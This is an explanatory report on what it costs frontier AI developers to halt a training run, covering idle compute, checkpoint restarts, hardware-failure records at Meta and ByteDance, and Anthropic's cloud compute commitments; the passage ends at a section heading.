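# The economic and competitive costs of stopping a frontier AI training run midway

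## What it means to stop a training run, and how the cost is counted

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model on a cluster of computers, lasting weeks or months. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use tens of thousands of specialised chips at once for a large run. They sometimes stop a run early because hardware fails, the model stops learning properly, or they find something dangerous in the model or weak in the security around it. In 2026 safety became a practical reason to stop. OpenAI held back training of its most powerful models in September after a security incident with an internal model, and Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down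 weakens their competitive position. How much a developer loses depends a good deal on what it stopped.

### A run, its cluster and its checkpoints

Pre-training is the first stage and usually the longest. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers called weights. Software feeds it text, the model predicts what comes next, and after every batch the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions. This continues for trillions of words. In post-training, the next stage, the developer usually shows the model examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a reward for success shifts the weights towards whatever worked.

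Pre-training and RL use the chips differently. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in lockstep on a single calculation and exchange results at every step over a very fast network, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. RL requires less coordination between chips because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. It also gets less arithmetic out of each chip. Denain and Wu (2026) included this difference in their cost estimates for the research institute Epoch AI, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

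Training software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It contains the weights, the running averages used to calculate the next adjustments, the position in the training data, and the settings that change during the run. With these, engineers can resume on the same cluster or a similar one almost as if nothing had happened, losing only the work done since the last save. Hardware faults routinely force restarts like this, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, includes a formula for them in its 2026 model of what rented chips really cost.

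A checkpoint saves the model's weights, but not the software environments in which the model attempts its tasks during an RL run. If the developer stopped the run because those environments were insecure, it can't resume from the checkpoint until someone has rebuilt them.

### Five events that share a name

People use the word "pause" for at least five things that a developer can do, and the costs differ.

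A developer can delay the start of a training run, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks so that the company could improve its security and the model's alignment. Because the run had not started, there was no half-trained model to worry about. A developer that knows a delay is coming can also plan other work for the chips in advance.

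A training run can be suspended and later resumed from its latest checkpoint, so very little training is lost. But the stop may come without warning and leave the cluster idle.

The developer can roll the run back, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding the training done since. This makes sense when the training itself was at fault, for instance when some of the tasks rewarded unwanted behaviour. The run may start again the same afternoon, but the developer still pays a second time for the stretch it discarded.

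A developer can abandon the run and never finish the model. The data, the code and whatever the team learned remain useful for the next run.

A developer can also stop only part of the work. OpenAI described a halt of this kind in August 2026. Its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were on hold while smaller training, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that some training of its Astra models already met its new security standard, and that many other workloads would wait until engineers had moved them to safer environments, starting with safety and alignment work. It assessed each workload individually before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Because workloads can resume at different times,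 a partial halt has no single length, and a figure like "two weeks" may be right for one workload but badly wrong for another.

### The cost as a sum

Five terms cover most of what a halt can cost:

> cost of a halt = idle capacity + discarded work + repair and restart + staff time + value lost through later release

Idle capacity is computing power that the developer pays for but has no useful work for during the halt. It's the easiest of the five to calculate:

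> idle capacity = share of the cluster left idle × hourly cost of the cluster × hours

The hourly cost is the number of chips times the price of one chip for one hour. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for chips of the H100's generation. These costs are not unique to stops made for safety. Ordinary gaps between jobs also raise the effective cost of each run, according to Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026).

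A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips that each cost $2.50 an hour, so its cluster costs $6 million a day. If it suspends its training run for 14 days and every chip stands idle, the idle capacity costs $84 million. If it can move 80% of the chips to other work of equal value, that cost drops to $16.8 million.

This estimate assumes that the other jobs are as valuable to the developer as the halted run. If they are worth only half as much, half the value of the 80% of chips still in use is lost, so the effective idle share is 60% and the cost is $50.4 million. A utilisation chart would look the same in both cases.

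Discarded work is the computing that the developer must repeat. If the hypothetical developer also rolls back three days of training, repeating them takes three more days on the cluster and adds $18 million. If it only pauses the run soon after saving a checkpoint, this cost is close to zero.

Repair and restart covers whatever the developer has to fix before training can continue, plus the tests that show the fix works. OpenAI said that its new safeguards in August took "substantial engineering work" and that it "incurred great cost", Fortune reported, but those statements don't include a figure. Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the work needs. That cost continues after the restart. On the invented cluster, a 20% overhead on everything would come to $1.2 million a day, and after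 70 days it would equal the $84 million cost of a fortnight of complete idleness. It's debatable whether this overhead belongs in the cost of the halt. A developer that installed the same monitoring without stopping would pay it too, so it's better to count it as a cost of the safeguard rather than the halt, unless the developer adopted the safeguard only because of the halt.

The cost of staff time is the pay of people who wait, or who make repairs instead of building something. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a median of $330,000 a year for a researcher or engineer, including equity, taxes and benefits. At that rate, 200 people cost about $2.5 million for two weeks. This is small compared with the cost of the chips, although pay is probably a poor guide to what the best engineers would have produced in that time.

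Stopping a run also loses value by delaying the model's release. A model that comes out two weeks late earns nothing in those two weeks, some customers may settle on a rival's product, and the developer's lead (the time a rival would need to match its best model) shrinks. This loss may well be the largest part of the cost, though it doesn't appear on any invoice. Amodei, in the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Chief executives have reasons to stress their sacrifices, but there is also some evidence from a decision unrelated to safety. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less computing power than GPT-4.5, and Epoch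 AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* attributes this partly to the extra time a bigger effort would have taken, which the company likely didn't want to spend under strong market pressure. If that's right, OpenAI preferred a smaller run to a later release.

Adding up the terms can count the same loss twice. When a halted run occupies its cluster for two extra weeks, it delays whatever the developer had planned to do there next. The first term already includes the cost of displacing that work, so the last term should cover only the delay to the halted model, not the delay to its successor.

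### Money already spent, and money owed anyway

Suppose the hypothetical developer finds a serious problem 45 days into a 90-day run, after spending $270 million on computing. That money is a sunk cost, which means the developer can't recover it whether or not it finishes the run, so it isn't a reason to continue. The developer should compare the further $270 million that the second half will cost with what the finished model will be worth after subtracting any harm it might do.

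The work already done matters only because it makes finishing cheaper. Another $270 million now buys a model that would cost $540 million from scratch. That is a good reason to continue, unless the developer couldn't safely use the finished model. Likewise, the sum counts discarded work at the cost of repeating it, so throwing it away costs nothing if nobody would want to repeat it.

Money that the developer still owes is a bit harder to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Rentals on this scale, where Anthropic's commitments run to many billions of dollars, can be take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays a minimum amount whether or not it uses the hardware. If the hypothetical developer has such a contract,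 it owes $84 million for the fortnight whether or not it trains. The halt did not cause that bill, so a company would be wrong to count it as a cost of stopping.

The halt does cause the loss of whatever those 33.6 million chip-hours would have produced. This is an opportunity cost, the value of the best use given up when a resource stands idle or goes to something else. The $2.50 in the formula only approximates that value, but it is a reasonable estimate because the developer presumably expected each chip-hour to be worth at least its price when it signed the contract. If each chip-hour of the halted run was worth $5 to the developer, the loss is $168 million, whatever the contract price.

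The net cost of a halt also depends on the rental contract, even when the lost output is the same. A developer that rents chips by the hour can return them for the fortnight and save $84 million to set against the lost output. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips, so it saves nothing unless it can sublet them.

Stopping a run also saves little for a developer that owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47–65% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, staff 29–49% (including equity) and energy 2–6%. The web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), gives 67% as the top of the hardware range. These models are too old for the percentages to apply to a run in 2026, but the breakdown does suggest that an owner saves little by switching the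 machines off, since electricity is about the only cost that stops. GPT-4's hardware cost around $800 million to buy, while the final training run used up $40 million in hardware value and energy. Chips also lose value when idle, because better ones keep coming out. At the paper's depreciation rate, $800 million of new hardware loses about $10 million in two weeks, whether or not it is in use.

### How much developers spend, and how easily a cluster changes jobs

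Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for a leading model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. For 2026, the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on all computing, including what it uses to serve customers. That is about $137 million a day, so the completely idle fortnight in the hypothetical example would cost what OpenAI spends on computing in about 15 hours. A real halt would probably cost more, since the largest runs of 2026 are presumably much bigger than the hypothetical one.

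Most of the research money doesn't go to the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final training runs:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share taken by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
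| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. The error bars are wide, especially for MiniMax, where a single family of video models accounts for much of the difference. Still, the three companies are very different, and final runs account for a minority of the total at each. In their 2024 paper, Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 is closer to ten to one, although that figure covers all of the company's research and the older one covers a single model.

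A developer can probably put most of the chips freed by a halt to other work, which lowers the cost. If final runs take about a tenth of research computing, a developer that stops them all needs to expand its other research by only about a ninth to fill the gap. Researchers at these companies generally want to run more experiments than their chips allow. Small experiments don't need thousands of chips working in sync, so a pre-training cluster can run them, though less efficiently. The chips can also serve users, which took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. A developer could also rent out spare capacity, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google, but finding a tenant for two weeks at no notice would be harder.

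The yearly average understates the share of a developer's chips that a final run uses while it lasts, because the run is short and concentrated. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and it estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew that year from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents. If the growth was steady, the run used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips while it lasted. No developer has enough equally valuable experiments ready to fill half its chips at short notice. The first few thousand chips would go to the experiments that researchers want most, and the rest would go to less valuable ones. An 80% reassignment at equal value, as in the invented example, is therefore optimistic for a sudden stop and more plausible for a delay that the developer planned.

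Reassigning the chips also raises the question of what the halt achieves. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would use the time and computing to post-train them, as part of a natural cycle. Another commenter replied that a cover story on so public a promise would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. Neither had evidence about where the chips went. But the suspicion follows from how the cost is counted, since a halt costs least when the chips go straight to other work on new models, which is also when it slows the developer least.

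The low share of final runs limits the cost of a halt only if the reason for halting applies to them alone. Sometimes other work has to stop too. OpenAI's security standard in August applied to all workloads involving Astra or cyber models, including evaluations and training, and experiments with the same models would have had to wait in the same queue for secure environments.

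## Interruptions by hardware failure at Meta and ByteDance

Most stops in a large training run happen for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a broken chip, a failed network switch, or an engineer wanting to change the code. Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, have published detailed records of such stops. These records give a fairly good idea of the purely technical losses from stopping and restarting a run.

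### How often runs stop, and how much time they lose

The best-known record comes from the pre-training of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of that run, on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. The run stopped 466 times in that period, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for jobs like upgrading firmware or updating the dataset. The other 419 were unplanned, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unplanned stops, faults in the chips' memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

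Despite the interruptions, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all of the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. The lost time was at most about 130 hours of the 54 days, or 17 minutes per stop on average.

ByteDance did better on a smaller cluster, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In a three-month run on 9,600 chips, up to 97% of the time went to productive training. ByteRobust, a system that detects faults, removes suspect machines and restarts the run, resolved 175 incidents in that run and 125 in a one-month run of a larger model. These totals include 20 stops in the first run and 31 in the second that engineers requested to change code or data.

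Fewer chips means fewer failures, so the gap between 90% and 97% doesn't show that ByteDance's methods were better than Meta's. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has since reached 95–97% on about 32,000 chips, and that the usual way of restarting breaks down on a cluster three times that size.

| Run | Chips | Share of time spent training |
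|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, later recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting the whole cluster | about 100,000 | 44% (calculated) |
| Meta, restarting only the failed group | about 100,000 | 80% (calculated) |

With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting everything takes up to 10 of them. That leaves 8 minutes of training out of 18, or 44%. The new method splits the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 chips, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group has to restart. All 12 groups stall for about 3 minutes, then 11 of them carry on for the 7 minutes that the twelfth still needs:

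> (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

Salpekar and colleagues measured the 3-minute stall in a single test on about 98,000 chips, by deliberately shutting down one group. They haven't yet shown 80% over a full run.

### From the stop to the restart

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) divides the time a job loses while it has its machines into three parts: saving checkpoints, restarting, and repeating the training done since the last checkpoint.

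Training has to pause while the software copies the model's state out of the chips, because the next step would change it. This pause used to be long enough to matter, but *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) cut it to 0.59 seconds for a model with 405 billion weights on 8,960 chips. The software copies the state into the host machines' ordinary memory, then writes it to permanent storage while training continues. The whole save takes about 51 seconds. Engineers can wait for a save to finish before a planned stop, but they can't do this when a chip fails.

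On Meta's research clusters, software checks the health of each machine every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, the scheduler removes the machine at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere. If the fault is minor, the scheduler lets the current jobs finish first. ByteDance handles code changes similarly. An urgent fix stops the run immediately, but other changes wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, so that one restart can both recover from the failure and apply the changes. A developer could time a safety halt the same way if the finding could wait a few hours.

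**Testing.** The engineers, or more often their software, then look for the fault. When there is a clear error message, ByteDance typically detects the failure within about a minute and locates it in 2 to 15 minutes. Its software, ByteRobust, tests the chips, then the connections inside each machine, then those between neighbouring machines. If every test passes, it retries the run, and if the run still fails, it undoes recent changes to the code. It sometimes removes eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because identifying exactly which ones are faulty would leave thousands of working chips idle for longer.

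Requesting a new set of machines can take up to five minutes on Meta's largest cluster, so both companies keep spares ready. ByteDance found that four spare machines were enough for a job on 1,024 machines, except in rare cases. All the chips then have to reconnect to each other. In Meta's tests, this took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

To restart, each machine loads its part of the checkpoint, which took a little over two minutes in the ByteCheckpoint run. The first training step then takes up to several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare the data and compile code. After that, the run repeats any training done since the last save.

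### The expected loss

A failure can come at any moment between two saves, so on average it comes halfway:

> expected time lost per failure = half the interval between checkpoints + recovery time

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model called Ling-1T, gives an interval of 48 minutes between checkpoints, so a failure would lose 24 minutes of work on average. ByteDance found that recovery often took more than 10 minutes on about 10,000 chips before it made improvements, so a reasonable total is 34 minutes. On the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, that costs about $142,000. The two fully idle weeks in the earlier example cost $84 million, almost 600 times as much.

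Saving more often reduces the repeated work but interrupts training more. The Ling-1T report works out the best compromise. If each save costs *C* minutes of training and the run fails *F* times a day, then an interval of *s* minutes loses this many minutes a day, on top of recovery time:

> 1440*C*/*s* + *F* × *s*/2

The first term is the time lost to saving and the second is the time lost to repeating work. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives *s* = √(2880*C*/*F*). With one failure a day, the best interval is 48 minutes if each save pauses training for 48 seconds. With Llama 3's 8.6 stops a day and ByteCheckpoint's pause of 0.59 seconds, the best interval is under two minutes. ByteRobust saves after every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

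The formula also suggests that Meta's 44% is too high, because that calculation counts the 10 minutes of recovery but not the time spent repeating lost steps. Meta's system normally saves to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a run that fails every 18 minutes would often fail before its next save. The old method would need far more frequent saves to approach 44%. The new method mostly avoids repeating steps because a restarted group copies the current state from a healthy one.

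All of this assumes that the latest checkpoint is good. If it isn't, the run may have to roll back much further. Anthropic's three-day rollback in 2026 covered 180 times the 24 minutes of training that an average failure would lose at Ling-1T's checkpoint interval.

### What else an RL run has to restore

An RL run has more parts than a pre-training run. Some chips, called the trainer, adjust the model's weights, while others run copies of the model that attempt the tasks. Ordinary computers run the tools and the sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for the tasks. A single RL step can take minutes or hours, compared with seconds in pre-training, and generating attempts often takes most of that time.

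This makes a full restart wasteful, because the attempts in progress are lost. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that restarts only the part that failed. If the trainer breaks, the copies keep generating attempts while it recovers. The system also saves a checkpoint after every step. Otherwise, the trainer could come back with older weights than the copies, and the run would have to return to the last saved step and regenerate its attempts. The system was tested on 256 chips with a small model learning mathematics, and the trainer was made to fail at intervals of a tenth of the run. With this system, the run spent over 80% of its time productively, against 60% with ByteRobust, and finished 8.4–17.4% sooner. Chen and colleagues chose the failure rate themselves, so these figures describe a stress test more than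 normal operation.

The copies of the model are probably the easiest part to restore. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that keeps a standby process ready for each copy and can replace a failed one in about a second, compared with tens of seconds for a restart from scratch.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, routinely pauses RL jobs because its scheduler can reassign any job's chips to a more urgent job at any time. This makes its methods unusually relevant to a deliberate halt. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software records every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model generates it, so that an interrupted attempt can continue from where it stopped. Restarting unfinished attempts would be simpler, but it would bias the training because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. They would be over-represented among the completed attempts, and the model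 would learn to write shorter answers.

DeepSeek also keeps the sandboxes running while the job is paused and logs every command with its result. When the job resumes, the software replays the logged results instead of running the commands again, because some commands do damage if they run twice. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) explains that since DeepSeek-V4.1, the program that manages each attempt has run outside the pool of chips that the scheduler can take away, so a paused job only has to reconnect. This only works if the sandboxes stay up during the pause, so it wouldn't help if training were halted because the sandboxes were insecure.

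### Whether stopping harms the model

The evidence suggests that stopping a pre-training run only delays the model. Wan and colleagues found that, in a production run of a 175-billion-weight model on 2,080 chips, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its data) was exactly the same before and after ByteCheckpoint resumed the run. ByteDance's engineers routinely check for this. After a deliberate restart, they sometimes resume from several steps earlier than necessary to confirm that the repeated steps give the same loss down to the last bit.

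A developer that lends its chips to other projects during a halt may get back a different number of them. ByteCheckpoint can load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips, and in tests on a smaller model the loss continued smoothly. Salpekar and colleagues tested whether a model turns out worse when groups of chips drop out and rejoin during training. They trained models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 chips, and even with three groups missing for thousands of steps, they saw some fluctuation but no lasting difference. They acknowledge that extrapolating from this to full scale is questionable.

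None of these tests stopped a run for weeks. A stored file doesn't change with age, so there is no obvious reason a longer gap would harm a pre-training run, provided the developer also keeps the matching code and data. An RL run seems more at risk because its tasks may depend on tools that other people update during the gap.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint also doesn't fix the original problem. DeepSeek's pre-training had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped them only for a while, and the engineers had to change how the model was trained to get rid of them.

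### Faults that take longer to explain

Hardware faults are usually quick to fix because engineers can look for the cause afterwards. ByteRobust replaces the suspect machines with spares and resumes training. When it reverts a code change, the team responsible examines that code while training continues on the old version.

Faults that are hard to find take the longest to resolve. Some chips, for example, produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the machines with this fault. At Meta, this kind of numerical problem caused 37 interruptions in the job on 32,000 chips. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

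A safety halt is closer to these cases, but it can last much longer. If the problem is in the model's behaviour, there is no spare model to swap in, and the halt lasts until someone can explain the behaviour or show that a fix works. The restart would probably still take minutes, but a developer can't use the records from Meta and ByteDance to predict how long the investigation before it will take.

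## Anthropic's compute contracts

A developer keeps paying for its computers while engineers look for the cause of a problem and test a fix. Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of these bills in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, released on 26 October 2026. American companies must use this document to tell investors about their finances, contracts and risks. Anthropic amended the prospectus several times in November, and some of the numbers changed substantially.

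### How much Anthropic has promised

The first version of Anthropic's S-1 left the total of the company's commitments blank, so reporters added up the individual deals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542–567 billion. Anthropic supplied the total a week later, in its amendment of 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that total as $895.4 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. Most of the money is for computing and the infrastructure around it.

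Anthropic would not owe all of this if it stopped using the chips. About $213.8 billion of the November total comes from deals that a party can still cancel or that depend on conditions not yet met, such as the supplier finding a loan or a building. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that nearly all of this amount falls due after September 2027. The firmest part of the total is the minimum spending that Anthropic has promised to three cloud companies, which is $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

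| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | breach by Microsoft, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
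| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with certain adjustments and exceptions. If a supplier breaches its contract, Anthropic is released only if the supplier fails to fix the breach. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, or $94 million a day. Actual payments start lower because the cloud providers earn the money only as they deliver the capacity.

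Anthropic's own customers have much more freedom to cut their spending than Anthropic does. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June, Anthropic's signed contracts for services it had yet to provide were worth about $10.8 billion, around 2% of the $475 billion it had promised to cloud companies. Anthropic has started to offer businesses lower prices in return for fixed minimums over several years, which would narrow the gap.

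Customers use finished models, which continue to work and earn money while a halt delays the next one. But a rival could release a better model in the meantime. Customers could then switch within days, while Anthropic's largest compute contracts run for years.

### The SpaceX agreement

Anthropic's most flexible large contract is with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI and owns large data centres in Memphis. Willison (2026) quotes the original terms from SpaceX's own prospectus of May 2026. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, at a reduced rate for the first two months, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The bill under those terms is easy to work out:

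> $1.25 billion × 12 ÷ 365 ≈ $41 million a day
>
> $41 million × 90 days ≈ $3.7 billion

So if Anthropic had given notice on the first day of a halt, it would still have paid about $3.7 billion before the rent stopped.

The agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so the price works out to roughly $5.30 per chip-hour, about twice the $2.50 in the hypothetical example. Newer chips may explain part of the difference, and suppliers generally charge more when the customer can leave soon.

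The right to leave turned out to start later than the first filing suggested. Musk described the deal as a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice after that. SpaceX then amended its prospectus to add that neither party could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The two companies later enlarged the deal and moved the date again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set the old terms beside those in Anthropic's October filing:

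| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion a month | about $3.1 billion a month |
| Rent per day | $41 million | $102 million |
| Rent over 90 days' notice | $3.7 billion | $9.2 billion |
| First possible notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. If Anthropic decided at the start of that month to leave both agreements as soon as possible, it could leave one in early April and the other at the end of May. By then it would have paid between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the rent divides between the two.

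A 90-day notice period would save money only in a halt of more than three months, so it is little help with the halts of 2026, which were planned or described in weeks. Giving notice also ends the contract permanently, so the developer would have to find other chips before it could resume training at the same scale.

Another drawback of short notice is that the supplier can use it too. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", explaining that SpaceX might need the computing power back. But SpaceX would now lose a lot if Anthropic left. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. A customer of that size could perhaps negotiate a pause.

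### What two weeks of research computing costs

A halt to training mainly affects research chips, so their cost is a better starting point than the whole compute bill. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. That is about $54 million a day, or $750 million for a two-week halt that idled every research chip.

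This is probably too high. According to Zinner, all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, including the chips that serve customers, cost 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in those six months, or about $9.0 billion. Research computing alone therefore can't have cost $9.7 billion. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as salaries. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that was computing, about $6.6 billion is left for research, or $36 million a day.

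Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, 77% more than in the second. If research took the same share of this spending as before, about 73%, it cost $78 million a day.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per day | Cost for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Research, first half of 2026, as Kahn reports it | $54 million | $750 million |
| Research, first half of 2026, corrected | $36 million | $510 million |
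| Research, third quarter, at the same share | $78 million | $1.1 billion |
| All computing, third quarter | $107 million | $1.5 billion |

The research estimates are upper limits on what Anthropic would pay for idle research chips in those periods, because a halt is unlikely to idle all of them. When one run stops, the others continue, along with thousands of smaller experiments. If a large run took between a fifth and a half of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter, the share GPT-4.5 probably took at OpenAI, the chips it released would cost between $300 million and $750 million over two weeks. OpenAI's fleet in 2024 is an imperfect model for Anthropic's in 2026, but the range gives a rough idea of the cost.

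Anthropic could then find other work for many of those chips. Forlini reports that it has spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud suppliers. The software covers chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. A company with one kind of chip in one data centre would have fewer places to send the work.

Anthropic also seems to have plenty of other work for chips freed by a halted run. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. It buys such capacity when demand is high. The freed chips could have done some of the same work, but that would have saved money only if Anthropic could then have rented less.

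More likely, Anthropic would use the chips to serve more customers. In the first half of the year it earned $16.3 billion from services that cost about $2.4 billion to provide. At that ratio, a chip moved from research to serving customers would earn several times its rental cost, as long as customers wanted the extra capacity. It's hard to know how much more customers would have bought at two weeks' notice. Some would probably have used more if Anthropic had raised its usage limits or cut its prices for those two weeks.

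The chips can also run safety tests. A developer that halts a training run because of the model's behaviour needs computing power to reproduce that behaviour, train possible fixes and check whether they work. It may want to run far more tests than it would normally have chips for.

All of this concerns only the rent, and leaves out the lost research and the delay to the next model.

### Why a longer halt is different

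Anthropic can easily afford two weeks of computing. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together that is almost 100 times the cost of all its computing for two weeks in the third quarter. It also expected to raise $56–63 billion before fees by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November.

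A halt of many months would be harder, because the contracts are sized for a company that keeps growing. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. The amount due after the first 12 months averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that pace, it would earn $68 billion a year, which would not cover the computing bill even before salaries. The bill could shrink if Anthropic ended its SpaceX contract or if suppliers failed to deliver some of the remaining capacity. Even so, the company writes that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

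Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange compute capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. To protect itself, he said, the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. This leaves some room to absorb a halt in training, but growth could fall below that scenario if demand were weak and the company had also stopped training better models.

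A long halt could also make it harder for Anthropic to borrow. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing through December 2030, partly on the condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. If a halt slowed sales enough that Anthropic missed a target, Google could defer the money when Anthropic needed it more.

### Why suppliers want fixed payments

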